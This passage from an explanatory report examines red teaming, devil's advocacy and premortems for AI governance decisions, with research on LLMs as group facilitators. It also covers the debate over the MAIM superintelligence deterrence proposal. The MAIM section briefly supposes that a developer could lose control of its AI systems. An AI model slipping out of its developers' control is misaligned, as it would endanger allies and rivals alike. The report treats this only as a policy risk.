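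Practitioners also use the terms loosely. Devil's advocacy as UFMCS teaches it falls between the two procedures, because the team must build the best case for the opposite position. In its example, the team starts from the position that the US government should not directly fund private schools and has to argue that it should, using both new evidence and evidence that the original argument ignored. The team produces an opposing case but no detailed scheme for funding schools. A minister who hears that a strategy has faced a devil's advocate should therefore ask what the advocate had to produce.

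Assigned dissent can become a ritual. The ministry warns that if colleagues give the advocate only "lip service", they may become more confident in a plan that nobody has really tested. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce cite academic studies in which devil's advocacy sometimes raised confidence in the favoured view. Gerber, the former member of Central Command's red team, quotes a 2024 study by the research institute Data & Society, which observed that organisations often "enroll red teaming for optics". Planners can guard against this by answering each objection in writing, so that an outsider can check the answers.

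### The premortem

In a premortem, a technique developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. In the version that UFMCS teaches, participants first learn the plan. The leader then tells them that it has failed, and each person spends several minutes alone writing reasons. They read these out one at a time while someone lists them. Once the list is complete, they return to the plan, decide what to do about each cause and name a person to make the change. They keep the list and review it as the plan goes ahead.

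The Uncertainty Project's *Pre-Mortem*, a guide for teams making decisions, forbids objections to any reason for the imagined failure while the group is still collecting reasons. A junior official takes less of a risk by doubting the minister's plan in a premortem than in an ordinary meeting, because the leader has asked everyone to explain the failure and having nothing to say would look worse than voicing a doubt.

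In *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar apply the technique to an organisation planning a new AI system. Their group marks any reason that several people wrote down independently. If only one person gave a reason, the group considers that person's expertise before deciding how much it matters. This safeguard is useful because the only lawyer in the room may be the only person able to spot a legal problem.

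The UK Ministry of Defence has the group trace each cause backwards until it reaches a decision in the plan. Suppose the licence has failed because a model from an unlicensed company helped someone build a weapon. No official had tested the model because the company trained it below the threshold. The threshold was out of date because lowering it required a new law, which the legislature took two years to pass. A new law was required because the drafters had given officials no power to change the threshold. The group stops there because this is a decision in the plan, which the drafters can still change.

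A premortem helps people say what they already suspect, but it cannot supply knowledge that nobody in the room has. It also produces plausible stories without showing how likely each one is. The Uncertainty Project therefore suggests an optional round in which the group estimates probabilities.

### A procedure for a company board

Janssen sets out a formal six-component procedure for boards, with rules about evidence and independence.

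| Component | What the team reads | What the team tests | What the team produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-alignment testing | Strategy documents, reasons for using AI, expected outcomes | Whether AI serves the organisation's purpose or the organisation is adopting it to look legitimate | A graded assessment of how well the AI plan fits the mission |
| Assumption mapping | Business case, forecasts, suppliers' claims, technical design choices | Which assumptions the strategy needs, and what evidence supports them | An assumption register with a condition that would prove each one false |
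| Dependency stress testing | Supplier contracts, system maps, critical operations | Whether the organisation could recover or leave if one supplier failed, or several failed together | A map of dependencies and of gaps in the evidence for recovery |
| Economic-fragility testing | Financial projections and ranges, capital commitments | Whether the case survives lower benefits, higher costs, slower adoption or expensive switching | An analysis of the break-even point and of what the organisation cannot undo |
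| Regulatory-exposure simulation | List of AI uses, their legal classification, the duties attached | Whether each duty has an owner, evidence and a date | A register of gaps in compliance and readiness |
| Accountability-boundary testing | Charts of responsibility, decision logs, suppliers' roles, plans for human oversight | Who can explain, approve, override or put right a decision | A map of responsibilities, including those nobody owns |

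Only assumption mapping covers the strategy's premises in general. The other five components focus on areas where AI can make a weak assumption damaging. Suppose a bank's board must decide whether to let an outside supplier's model approve or refuse personal loans. A loan officer who applies a mistaken rule might misjudge a few dozen applicants, while a model applying the same rule could misjudge every similar applicant to the bank.

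Janssen calls this operational leverage and lists four other kinds of exposure. Decisions may become harder to explain, and the bank may come to depend on a few suppliers. It may also have legal duties for a model that another company built, and responsibility may shift between organisations without anyone reassigning it.

### Grading the evidence

The team gives each assumption one of six grades.

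| Grade | State of the evidence | Consequence for the board |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | Current, traceable evidence supports the assumption | The board can defend relying on it unless other evidence contradicts it |
| Tested | A trial, simulation, pilot, audit or independent review supports it | The board has a stronger basis for approval |
| Inferred | Similar cases or expert judgement support it, without a direct test | The board must note the uncertainty explicitly |
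| Asserted | Someone has stated it without enough evidence | The board should not base a decision on it |
| Contradicted | Evidence counts against it or shows a serious inconsistency | The board must redesign the strategy, reject it or explicitly accept the risk |
| Unknown | Evidence is unavailable, out of reach or withheld | The board treats the absence as a finding |

One of the bank's assumptions is that the model predicts repayment at least as well as its loan officers do. Suppose the bank has run the model on five years of its own past loans, and the model did better than the officers. The team should then split the assumption in two. It could grade the part about applicants like those who received loans "tested", but the part about people the bank turned down only "inferred", because the bank does not know whether they would have repaid.

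The business case also states, without evidence, that the bank could move to another supplier within three months, so the team grades this premise "asserted". If the team then reads the contract and finds that it allows the supplier a year to hand over the bank's data, the grade becomes "contradicted".

A third assumption is that the supplier will warn the bank before changing the model. The supplier refuses to show the team its procedures, so the team grades this assumption "unknown".

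Each assumption gets an entry in the register. The entry for the second assumption would have an identifier, the statement and the part of the strategy that depends on it, here the lending programme. It would also include the grade, the evidence (the contract clause) and a condition that would falsify the assumption, such as a trial transfer taking longer than three months. It would list the kind of exposure, here dependence on a supplier, and the reason the assumption matters to approval. The entry would also list an owner, perhaps the head of procurement, who is responsible for the evidence as well as for delivery.

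Janssen warns against reading the grades as probabilities. The supplier may well intend to give notice of every change, but the grade stays "unknown" until someone can check. A bank can also have excellent documents showing what a supplier charges today and still face a price rise next year. A board that wants to know how likely an assumption is to fail needs a separate forecast.

The grades also do not form a simple ranking. "Tested" comes second in the table but gives a stronger basis than "documented", and an assumption can have a pilot in its favour and a contract against it.

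Loosely worded assumptions are also harder to grade consistently. The licensing rule's first assumption combines a well-supported claim with a doubtful one, so one reviewer might grade it "documented" because of the first claim and another might grade it "contradicted" because of the second.

### Who controls the red team

A red team can reach the right conclusion and still have no effect if the strategy's owner can narrow its questions, withhold documents or rewrite its report. Janssen's independence rules are meant to prevent all three. The board's audit committee, or another independent committee, commissions the work. The board records the scope in its minutes, and the strategy's owner cannot limit it. Managers may correct factual errors but may not delete, soften or rewrite findings, and their response stays separate from the team's report. The team presents its findings directly to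 the committee. It does not advise on implementation and has no financial stake in the strategy going ahead.

The red team treats a refusal of access as a finding. If the bank's managers withhold the supplier's contract, the team reports the refusal and grades the assumptions it could not check as "unknown". Otherwise, managers could gain by hiding a damaging document, because the board would see only a shorter report. Janssen considers a single serious breach, such as letting managers edit the findings, enough to compromise the whole exercise.

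Official handbooks rely more on a senior sponsor. In the UK Ministry of Defence's model, the sponsor sets the question and scope, gives the team its authority and must be ready to act on its findings. The ministry prefers a team formed for one project, ideally of about six people, that mixes experts with good analysts who do not know the subject. Its chapter on red teams warns that an unscrupulous user may commission "hatchet jobs" but sets no rule about who may edit the report, so much depends on the sponsor's character.

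The 2021 edition also shifted its emphasis from separate teams, which take time and money to set up, to a "red team mindset" that staff apply to their own work. This costs less, but staff are not independent when they review their own work. Ministers can also have a separate source of challenge. According to the UK Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge gave independent advice directly to the Defence Secretary.

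In the United States, UFMCS describes red teamers as normally working under a charter from an organisation's leaders. Stricter guidance from the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2016 called for red teams to be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from intelligence staff, with different people approving their reports, according to FAS's *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*. Oren (2026) reports in *Maximize Your Returns* that, in practice, red teams sit mostly inside intelligence sections, and that a search of Army records in September 2024 found only 235 red-team positions across the active Army, National Guard and Army Reserve.

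Janssen concedes that independence rules reduce the risk of capture by the client but don't remove it. A consultancy with no stake in the lending programme may still hope that the same committee will hire it for next year's review. The rules also work badly if the board champions the strategy. If the directors have already told shareholders that the bank will automate lending, a committee of those directors may not want to hear advice against it.

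### From findings to a decision

An independent red team also needs someone to respond to its challenges. When Central Command's red team questioned the plans for Afghanistan and Syria, no rule required planners to present the alternatives to decision-makers. Gerber proposes borrowing a practice from the US intelligence agencies, which since 2015 have required analysts to identify core assumptions, present credible alternatives and document why they rejected them.

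Janssen's board decision record names the strategy, lists the assumptions tested with their grades, and flags the important ones graded "asserted", "contradicted" or "unknown". It also covers unresolved problems with regulation, suppliers or accountability, the managers' response, and factual corrections. The board then approves the strategy, approves it with conditions, defers it, orders a redesign or rejects it. It records its reasons and the events that would lead it to reconsider.

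The bank's board might approve the lending model on condition that the supplier first completes a trial data transfer within three months, and agree to review the decision if the supplier changes owners. The board could also go ahead despite the contradicted assumption, but it would have to accept that risk explicitly, so the directors could not later claim they were unaware of it.

All of this takes time. In Artner and colleagues' interviews at US intelligence agencies, almost everyone said that many analysts find structured techniques too slow, especially for work with short deadlines. Gerber argues that discovering a bad assumption in the briefing room does less damage than discovering it on the battlefield. That is true when a red team catches an error and somebody corrects it, but the reviews that find nothing also take time.

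Janssen would reserve the full procedure for major commitments, such as those where AI makes consequential decisions, the organisation is spending heavily, or nobody could work out afterwards who was responsible for a harm. Janssen doesn't estimate what a review would cost. For a rough sense of military costs, Oren cites a Forbes report that the US Army redirected $2.5 million when it stopped funding the Fort Leavenworth school in 2021.

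### Four proposed tests of the procedure

Janssen proposes four ways to validate the procedure but reports no results from any of them. In one, a case reconstruction, researchers would apply the procedure to AI projects that failed or caused controversy and ask whether it would have exposed the crucial assumptions before approval. Reviewers who know that a project failed will easily find the assumption that made it fail, so a fair test would include successful projects and hide the outcomes.

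In a board simulation, researchers would have boards review an AI strategy with and without the red team's material. They would then compare which assumptions the boards noticed and what conditions they set.

An inter-rater test would measure how often independent reviewers give the same assumption the same grade. It probably requires the fewest resources of the four tests, and it should come first. If competent reviewers disagree about whether the bank's exit plan is "asserted" or "contradicted", the board's decision will depend partly on which reviewers it hired.

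In a field pilot, an organisation would use the procedure on a live decision, and researchers would record whether the findings changed the scope, controls, timing, supplier terms or conditions of approval. To learn whether the changes were improvements, the researchers would have to follow the results for years and preferably compare them with what a cheaper method, such as a premortem, would have achieved.

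## Does structured challenge improve decisions?

Nobody has yet tested Janssen's procedure, but researchers have run experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry since the 1970s, and on the premortem since about 2010. In most of these experiments, small groups of students or managers worked on a short exercise. Groups that had to argue usually made better decisions than groups that only looked for agreement. The evidence for premortems is weaker, because many premortem experiments measured people's confidence rather than the quality of their decisions.

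### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for a group to work through a business problem: devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry, and consensus, in which members talk until they agree. The two methods based on conflict led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily.

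Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, ran the comparison with fast-advancing middle managers who did strategic planning. The conflict methods again produced better decisions than consensus but left people less willing to accept them. This time the two conflict methods did equally well. With practice, managers under all three approaches decided better and faster, and minded the process less. An organisation that drops devil's advocacy after one unpleasant meeting may therefore be giving up too early.

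One explanation is that argument makes better use of what each member knows. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared the quality of each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used either conflict method did significantly better than that average, but consensus groups did not.

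Researchers disagree about which conflict method is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. The 1986 result on assumptions was the opposite. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers ran simulated companies. Dialectical inquiry left the companies better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did, and participants liked it best.

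The management researcher Charles Schwenk compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry using meta-analysis, which combines the numerical results of many studies. Schwenk (1989), *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies, so the answer depended partly on how the reviewer combined them. His 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy worked better than simply giving decision-makers an expert's advice. It did not show the same for dialectical inquiry on ill-structured tasks, which are problems with no agreed method of solution. Most AI governance decisions are ill-structured, so devil's advocacy is the better default, although it was the slower method in Stone and colleagues' experiment.

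Even devil's advocacy can narrow people's attention. Schwenk's 1984 paper *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* reports an experiment in which participants proposed strategies for a company after receiving an expert's analysis, a devil's advocate's critique, a dialectical inquiry or no help at all. Those who read the critique thought of more overall strategies than those who read either of the other aids, and the expert's report had less influence on their final recommendations. But they suggested fewer changes to particular functions of the company than those who received no help. Similarly, an advocate who attacks only the licensing rule's threshold might distract officials from whether evaluators can finish their tests on time.

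### Assigned and genuine dissent

People usually know that a devil's advocate is playing a part. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth ran an experiment to test whether this matters, described in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), an extract from Nemeth's book. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. They thought the arguments they read came from other group members, but the researchers had written them in advance. Two of the supposed members agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups, a third argued for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both versions used the same arguments.

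Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly produced more support for their original opinion, while those who had faced a genuine dissenter thought more widely. In a follow-up experiment, Nemeth's team compared the number and quality of solutions people proposed. Groups with a genuine dissenter again did better, even when the other groups knew that their devil's advocate held the assigned view. Nemeth argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that this is because people cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending.

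*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a similar result with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. A member who really preferred another option prevented this better than devil's advocacy did. The team drafting the licensing rule would therefore do better to invite a researcher such as Sara Hooker, who has called fixed compute thresholds shortsighted, than to ask one of its own members to pretend to oppose them.

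Genuine disagreement can also do harm. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles on top managers who disagreed about their firm's strategy. They found that these differences damaged relationships among the managers and disrupted the exchange of information, contrary to the conventional wisdom that such disagreement leads to better decisions. Amason (1996), in *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making*, had found in two samples that conflict has contradictory effects on the quality of decisions and on how well people accept them.

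These findings count only partly against red teams. The managers had to keep running a company together, while an outside critic can challenge a plan for a month and leave. Managers may also disagree more when their firm is already in trouble, which would make dissent look more harmful than it is. Still, the meta-analysis is a good reason not to put permanent opponents of a strategy in charge of carrying it out.

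### Does a premortem do more than lower confidence?

In a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had already happened, as they would in a premortem. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. An official who would normally think of ten ways for the licence to fail might think of thirteen, but the extra three could be trivial. *The premortem*, by Collins, shows that Gary Klein misdescribed the study in 2007 when he wrote that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. People who recommend the premortem often make a similar claim, that it makes teams 30% better at identifying why a plan might fail.

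The best-known test of the premortem itself measured confidence in a plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

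Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Suppose the drafters of the licensing rule think it has a 90% chance of working for five years, and a premortem lowers their estimate to 60%. The premortem has corrected a serious error if the real chance is 60%, but has created one if the real chance is 90%. Nobody carried out the students' lockdown plan, so the experiment cannot show whether their lower confidence was more accurate.

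Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, found the same effect on confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's plan for handling a security breach. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence more than imagining that it had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no significant difference, although a sample that small could easily miss a modest difference.

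*Problems with Premortems*, a 2021 poster by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports four studies in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem again reduced overconfidence. But people also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

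The participants in these experiments were individuals thinking about their own performance, and a team reviewing a policy may behave differently. Still, a ministry's officials might also blame outside causes, attributing the licence's failure to "foreign competition" and changing nothing. The UK Ministry of Defence's instruction to trace each cause back to a decision in the plan is a sensible safeguard, although none of these experiments tested it.

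Other studies did measure performance. Collins describes a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan. They were also better at identifying rare, severe problems that had occurred in the historical case the exercise was based on. This is the strongest evidence that a premortem can find real flaws, but it comes from a single scenario and around twenty teams.

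In *Premortem light*, teams of Army cadets, about fifty people in all, worked through six field challenges. They used a short premortem for half the challenges and their usual way of checking a plan for the rest. With the premortem, they made fewer errors, got stuck on a single idea less often, and took no longer overall.

However, a premortem may have little advantage over other ways of imagining failure. In one experiment, 72 people assessed their group's plan for an engineering task. Those who did a premortem and those who imagined a worst case did not differ significantly in how many reasons or solutions they produced, though the kinds differed. In a later experiment, 82 people assessed an unfamiliar plan, and those who did a premortem produced more reasons.

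The longest record of real use comes from the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility. EFCOG, a group of companies that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects there and concluded that the technique was very good at identifying risks. The review was not a controlled trial, so we can't tell how many of those risks the teams would have found without premortems.

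### Evidence from intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies have more experience with structured challenge than AI regulators do, and US law has directed US analysts to use it since 2004. But Artner and colleagues concluded that the agencies had made little effort to find out whether it improves their work. In a pilot review of a limited sample of intelligence reports, the minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes, but some of them did not make their key assumptions clear. The analysts who chose to use a technique may also have been more careful, or had more time, than the others.

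Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, assessed twelve techniques using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. Coulthart found moderate to strong evidence for three: devil's advocacy, brainstorming and the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst compares each piece of evidence with several possible explanations. The key assumptions check was not among them.

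The support for competing hypotheses has not lasted. By 2023, a re-examination of the experiments had found good evidence for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but none for competing hypotheses. Coulthart's own results had hinted at a problem with the technique's logic. It tells analysts to concentrate on evidence that contradicts an explanation, but weighing the evidence well seemed to matter more than looking for contradictions. A very small experiment, with 21 graduate students, suggested the same.

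Coulthart also surveyed 80 analysts at one agency and found that a third had never used the techniques. Analysts trained in them were more likely to use them, while time pressure made no significant difference. The time-pressure result fits poorly with the complaints about slowness in Artner and colleagues' interviews. People may cite lack of time when they really lack training or doubt that the techniques work.

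### AI systems as critics

An AI system could argue against a plan without any staff member risking their career or offending a colleague. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested AI facilitation in an experiment with 138 groups of three strangers, who had to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Each member held some facts that the others lacked, so the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing them. In two-thirds of the groups, the language model GPT-5 followed the discussion, summarised it, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It was not told which candidate was best.

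With the model, 52 of 92 groups (57%) chose correctly, compared with 15 of 46 (33%) without it. It made no difference whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. The gain is large, but some of it may come from greater agreement rather than better judgement. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. The experiment also cannot show how much the devil's advocacy contributed, because every group with the model had access to all three kinds of help.

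In an earlier and larger experiment, 281 groups of five chose a city for a sporting event (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025, *Bringing Everyone to the Table*). Each was assigned help from an older model (GPT-4o), help from a human facilitator, a written reminder to share information, or no help. The model got people to share more information, but neither it nor the human facilitator significantly changed the final choice.

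In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, every member's own information favoured the same wrong city, whereas in Córdova and colleagues' experiment, each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the groups had a reason to disagree from the start. A drafting team whose members all believe that training compute shows how dangerous a model is is more like the groups choosing a city. But Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator was not told to play devil's advocate, so nobody knows whether a critic would have led those groups to the right city.

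Other trials show why it matters what researchers measure. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and had a model raise counterarguments after every eight messages. People were more satisfied with their decisions, but the researchers did not independently measure whether the decisions were better. Juniors did not feel significantly safer about speaking up. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites work by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' predictions of risk under the right conditions.

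A planner might instead ask a model to find the weak assumptions on its own. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases that required the models to suggest explanations worth investigating, such as possible causes of an accident. They then let the models use twelve structured techniques from intelligence analysis. The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60, on a scale where about 360 points separated the best model from the worst. One problem was that the techniques led a model to discard possible explanations too soon. An office that adds these techniques to its AI system should therefore check that they help the model it uses.

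How the planner questions a model also matters. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly forecast events such as an airline's bankruptcy. They defined a crux as a factual question on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. When they asked models to name the cruxes in advance, the lists matched the real disagreements less well than a random shuffle would have. Extracting the cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many, so Reber and colleagues recommend comparing many forecasts when the stakes are high. For the licence, officials could ask a model thirty times whether the rule will work and study where its answers differ. This would show where the model's reasoning is unstable, but it would miss any false belief that appears in all thirty answers.

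### How far the evidence applies to AI governance

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours at most, and many used problems with a correct answer. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether their method helps when a problem has no correct answer, or when the members already know each other. In their task, the group collectively had all the information it needed. But no one in the licensing office knows how quickly developers will learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, and they will not find out by arguing about it. The results apply better when someone has relevant knowledge but has not shared it, such as an inspector who knows that companies could easily hide a split training run.

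The fall in acceptance is a bigger problem for a government than for a group of students. Inspectors, legislators and developers have to live with a licensing rule for years, and a slightly better rule could produce worse results if the people enforcing it resent how the office chose it. The 1989 study suggests practice helps, but the managers in it did not have to carry out their decisions.

Leaks are another risk that the experiments don't cover. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warn that news of a premortem could reach the press or Congress and reduce support for a strategy, and that some participants may use the exercise to weaken the plan. They have therefore run premortems in government quietly, with a trusted group and no written record. This conflicts with the usual advice to keep the list of possible causes of failure and return to it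 later. A ministry could compromise by recording each change to the plan and the reason for it, but not who raised the problem.

The evidence is good enough to justify cheap forms of challenge, such as an afternoon with a real sceptic or a premortem that ends in specific changes to the plan, both of which have some experimental support. It does not yet justify paying for a full red-team review instead, because none of these experiments compared one with a short exercise. A regulator that writes many rules could test this by randomly assigning draft rules to a short premortem or a full red-team review, then asking outside experts to judge the revised drafts without knowing which review each had received.

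## How did a proposal for deterring a superintelligence race hold up under criticism?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for preventing a dangerous race to build AI, has been tested for longer and in a less orderly way than any plan in the experiments on structured challenge. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published it in March 2025. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Critics at several institutes soon publicly disputed the strategy's premises, and Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied in September.

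### The proposal

The strategy combines limits on the spread of dangerous AI, investment to stay competitive, and deterrence, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Suppose an American company planned to set thousands of AI systems to designing their own successors. China's leaders would fear that the result would let the United States dominate them, so they would secretly corrupt the company's training runs. If that failed, they would escalate to open cyberattacks and then to missile strikes on data centres. The US government would foresee this and stop the project before it started. China would hold back from a similar project for the same reason.

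The name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering an attack. MAD deters an attack by threatening retaliation, whereas MAIM deters a project by threatening to attack it before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected such threats to arise anyway. They proposed that states make the threats less dangerous by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and giving rivals some view of what happens inside them.

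The argument needs six premises:

1. Automated AI research could give one state a decisive lead.
2. Rivals would see it coming.
3. They could sabotage the project.
4. Their threat to do so would be credible.
5. The threat would change the leading state's behaviour.
6. Each side could tell the other which projects it would not tolerate.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney separates two conclusions that people had drawn from this argument, a prediction that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they should. An objection can refute one without refuting the other. For example, if MAIM would be dangerously unstable, that is a reason not to encourage it, but not a reason to think it won't happen.

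### A decisive lead

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country will get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. They put China only about six months behind the United States. They add that China could probably steal a leading model's weights, and that a country without superintelligence could still protect enough nuclear weapons to strike back.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the premise by arguing that a lead of a few months could become enormous during an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research done entirely by AI systems. They quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who raises the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a six-month head start would equal five years of ordinary research. A stolen model would close part of the gap, though a thief with fewer chips could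 not run as many copies.

They also argue that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. This argument supports a weaker premise, that rival governments will fear a decisive lead. That fear is enough to explain why a state might attack, but it also means states could go to war over a lead that would never have appeared.

The debate continued after the reply. In a later paper, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields. Mazarr argues that even a brilliant discovery takes time to become an advantage, because people must validate it and manufacture whatever it makes possible, but accepts that leaders who believe in a sudden leap might still act on that belief.

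Hendrycks and Khoja also give a reason for sabotage that does not depend on anyone gaining a decisive lead. A developer could lose control of the systems it builds, which would threaten its allies as well as its rivals. Some of the case for deterrence would therefore hold even if Mazarr is right about gradual progress.

### Seeing it coming

Jason Ross Arnold makes the fullest objection to the second premise in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and use of data, which are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built with far less infrastructure than American companies used for theirs. Senior US officials said it had surprised them. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come too fast for spies to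 report, that research takes place at many sites, and that spying for early warning looks much like spying to steal technology.

A false alarm or a missed warning could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or the United States might miss a new model design and learn of China's lead too late.

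Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but not to the charge that MAIM won't work, because a state cannot deter a project it fails to notice. They do defend the premise about speed, saying that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence.

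They also expect visibility to improve once states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. David Abecassis had already called this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose authors speak for themselves. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it gets them only if others believe the threat.

Ordinary espionage could break the circle, and Hendrycks and Khoja point to the lax security at most AI laboratories. But Arnold considers Chinese laboratories much harder to infiltrate than American ones, so espionage probably works better for China, and the United States might be less well informed.

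A rival must also understand what it sees. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts expect competition to be gradual and see no moment of defeat approaching. Chinese concern appears to have grown since then. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, reports that in September 2026 China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. This concern is still less serious than a belief that American AI could end China's independence.

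### What sabotage can achieve

Abecassis argues that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch training closely, so they would probably notice damage and restart from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the two countries often sabotaged each other and both continued their projects more slowly.

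Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading projects depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These facts support the claim that sabotage would damage a project, but a block of that length would only delay it. Elsewhere in the reply they set a more modest goal of holding off dangerous projects for some years while states build a more stable arrangement. So they defend the feasibility of sabotage but claim less for what it would achieve.

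The two sides also seem to have different targets in mind. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But an attacker may not need to hit hundreds of sites if one project depends on a handful of very large data centres.

AI projects' vulnerability to sabotage can also change. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats this as an opportunity, because states could deliberately increase their visibility and capacity for sabotage to keep deterrence stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to racing but warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. The strategy aims to keep terrorists and thieves away from dangerous models, but better security against them would also remove the mildest ways for a rival state to intervene.

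### Who would risk an attack?

An attacker has to consider how the victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and the US government could then dismiss their threat to attack as a bluff.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not need a reliable ability to retaliate, one of the things these critics find missing, because the saboteur strikes first. That answers the comparison with MAD, but the stronger objection is about retaliation by the victim. To show that vague threats can work, they cite American generals' warnings of a nuclear response to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which no rival has seemed keen to test. This example makes the difficulty worse, because if those warnings protect the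 power grid, they may also protect a large data centre.

Their escalation ladder is a better answer. A state could start with small, covert attacks to show its resolve without risking everything at once. They also expect norms to change, as they did for nuclear deterrence, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930. This is a forecast, and until norms change, most governments will regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war.

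### Would the threat change anyone's plans?

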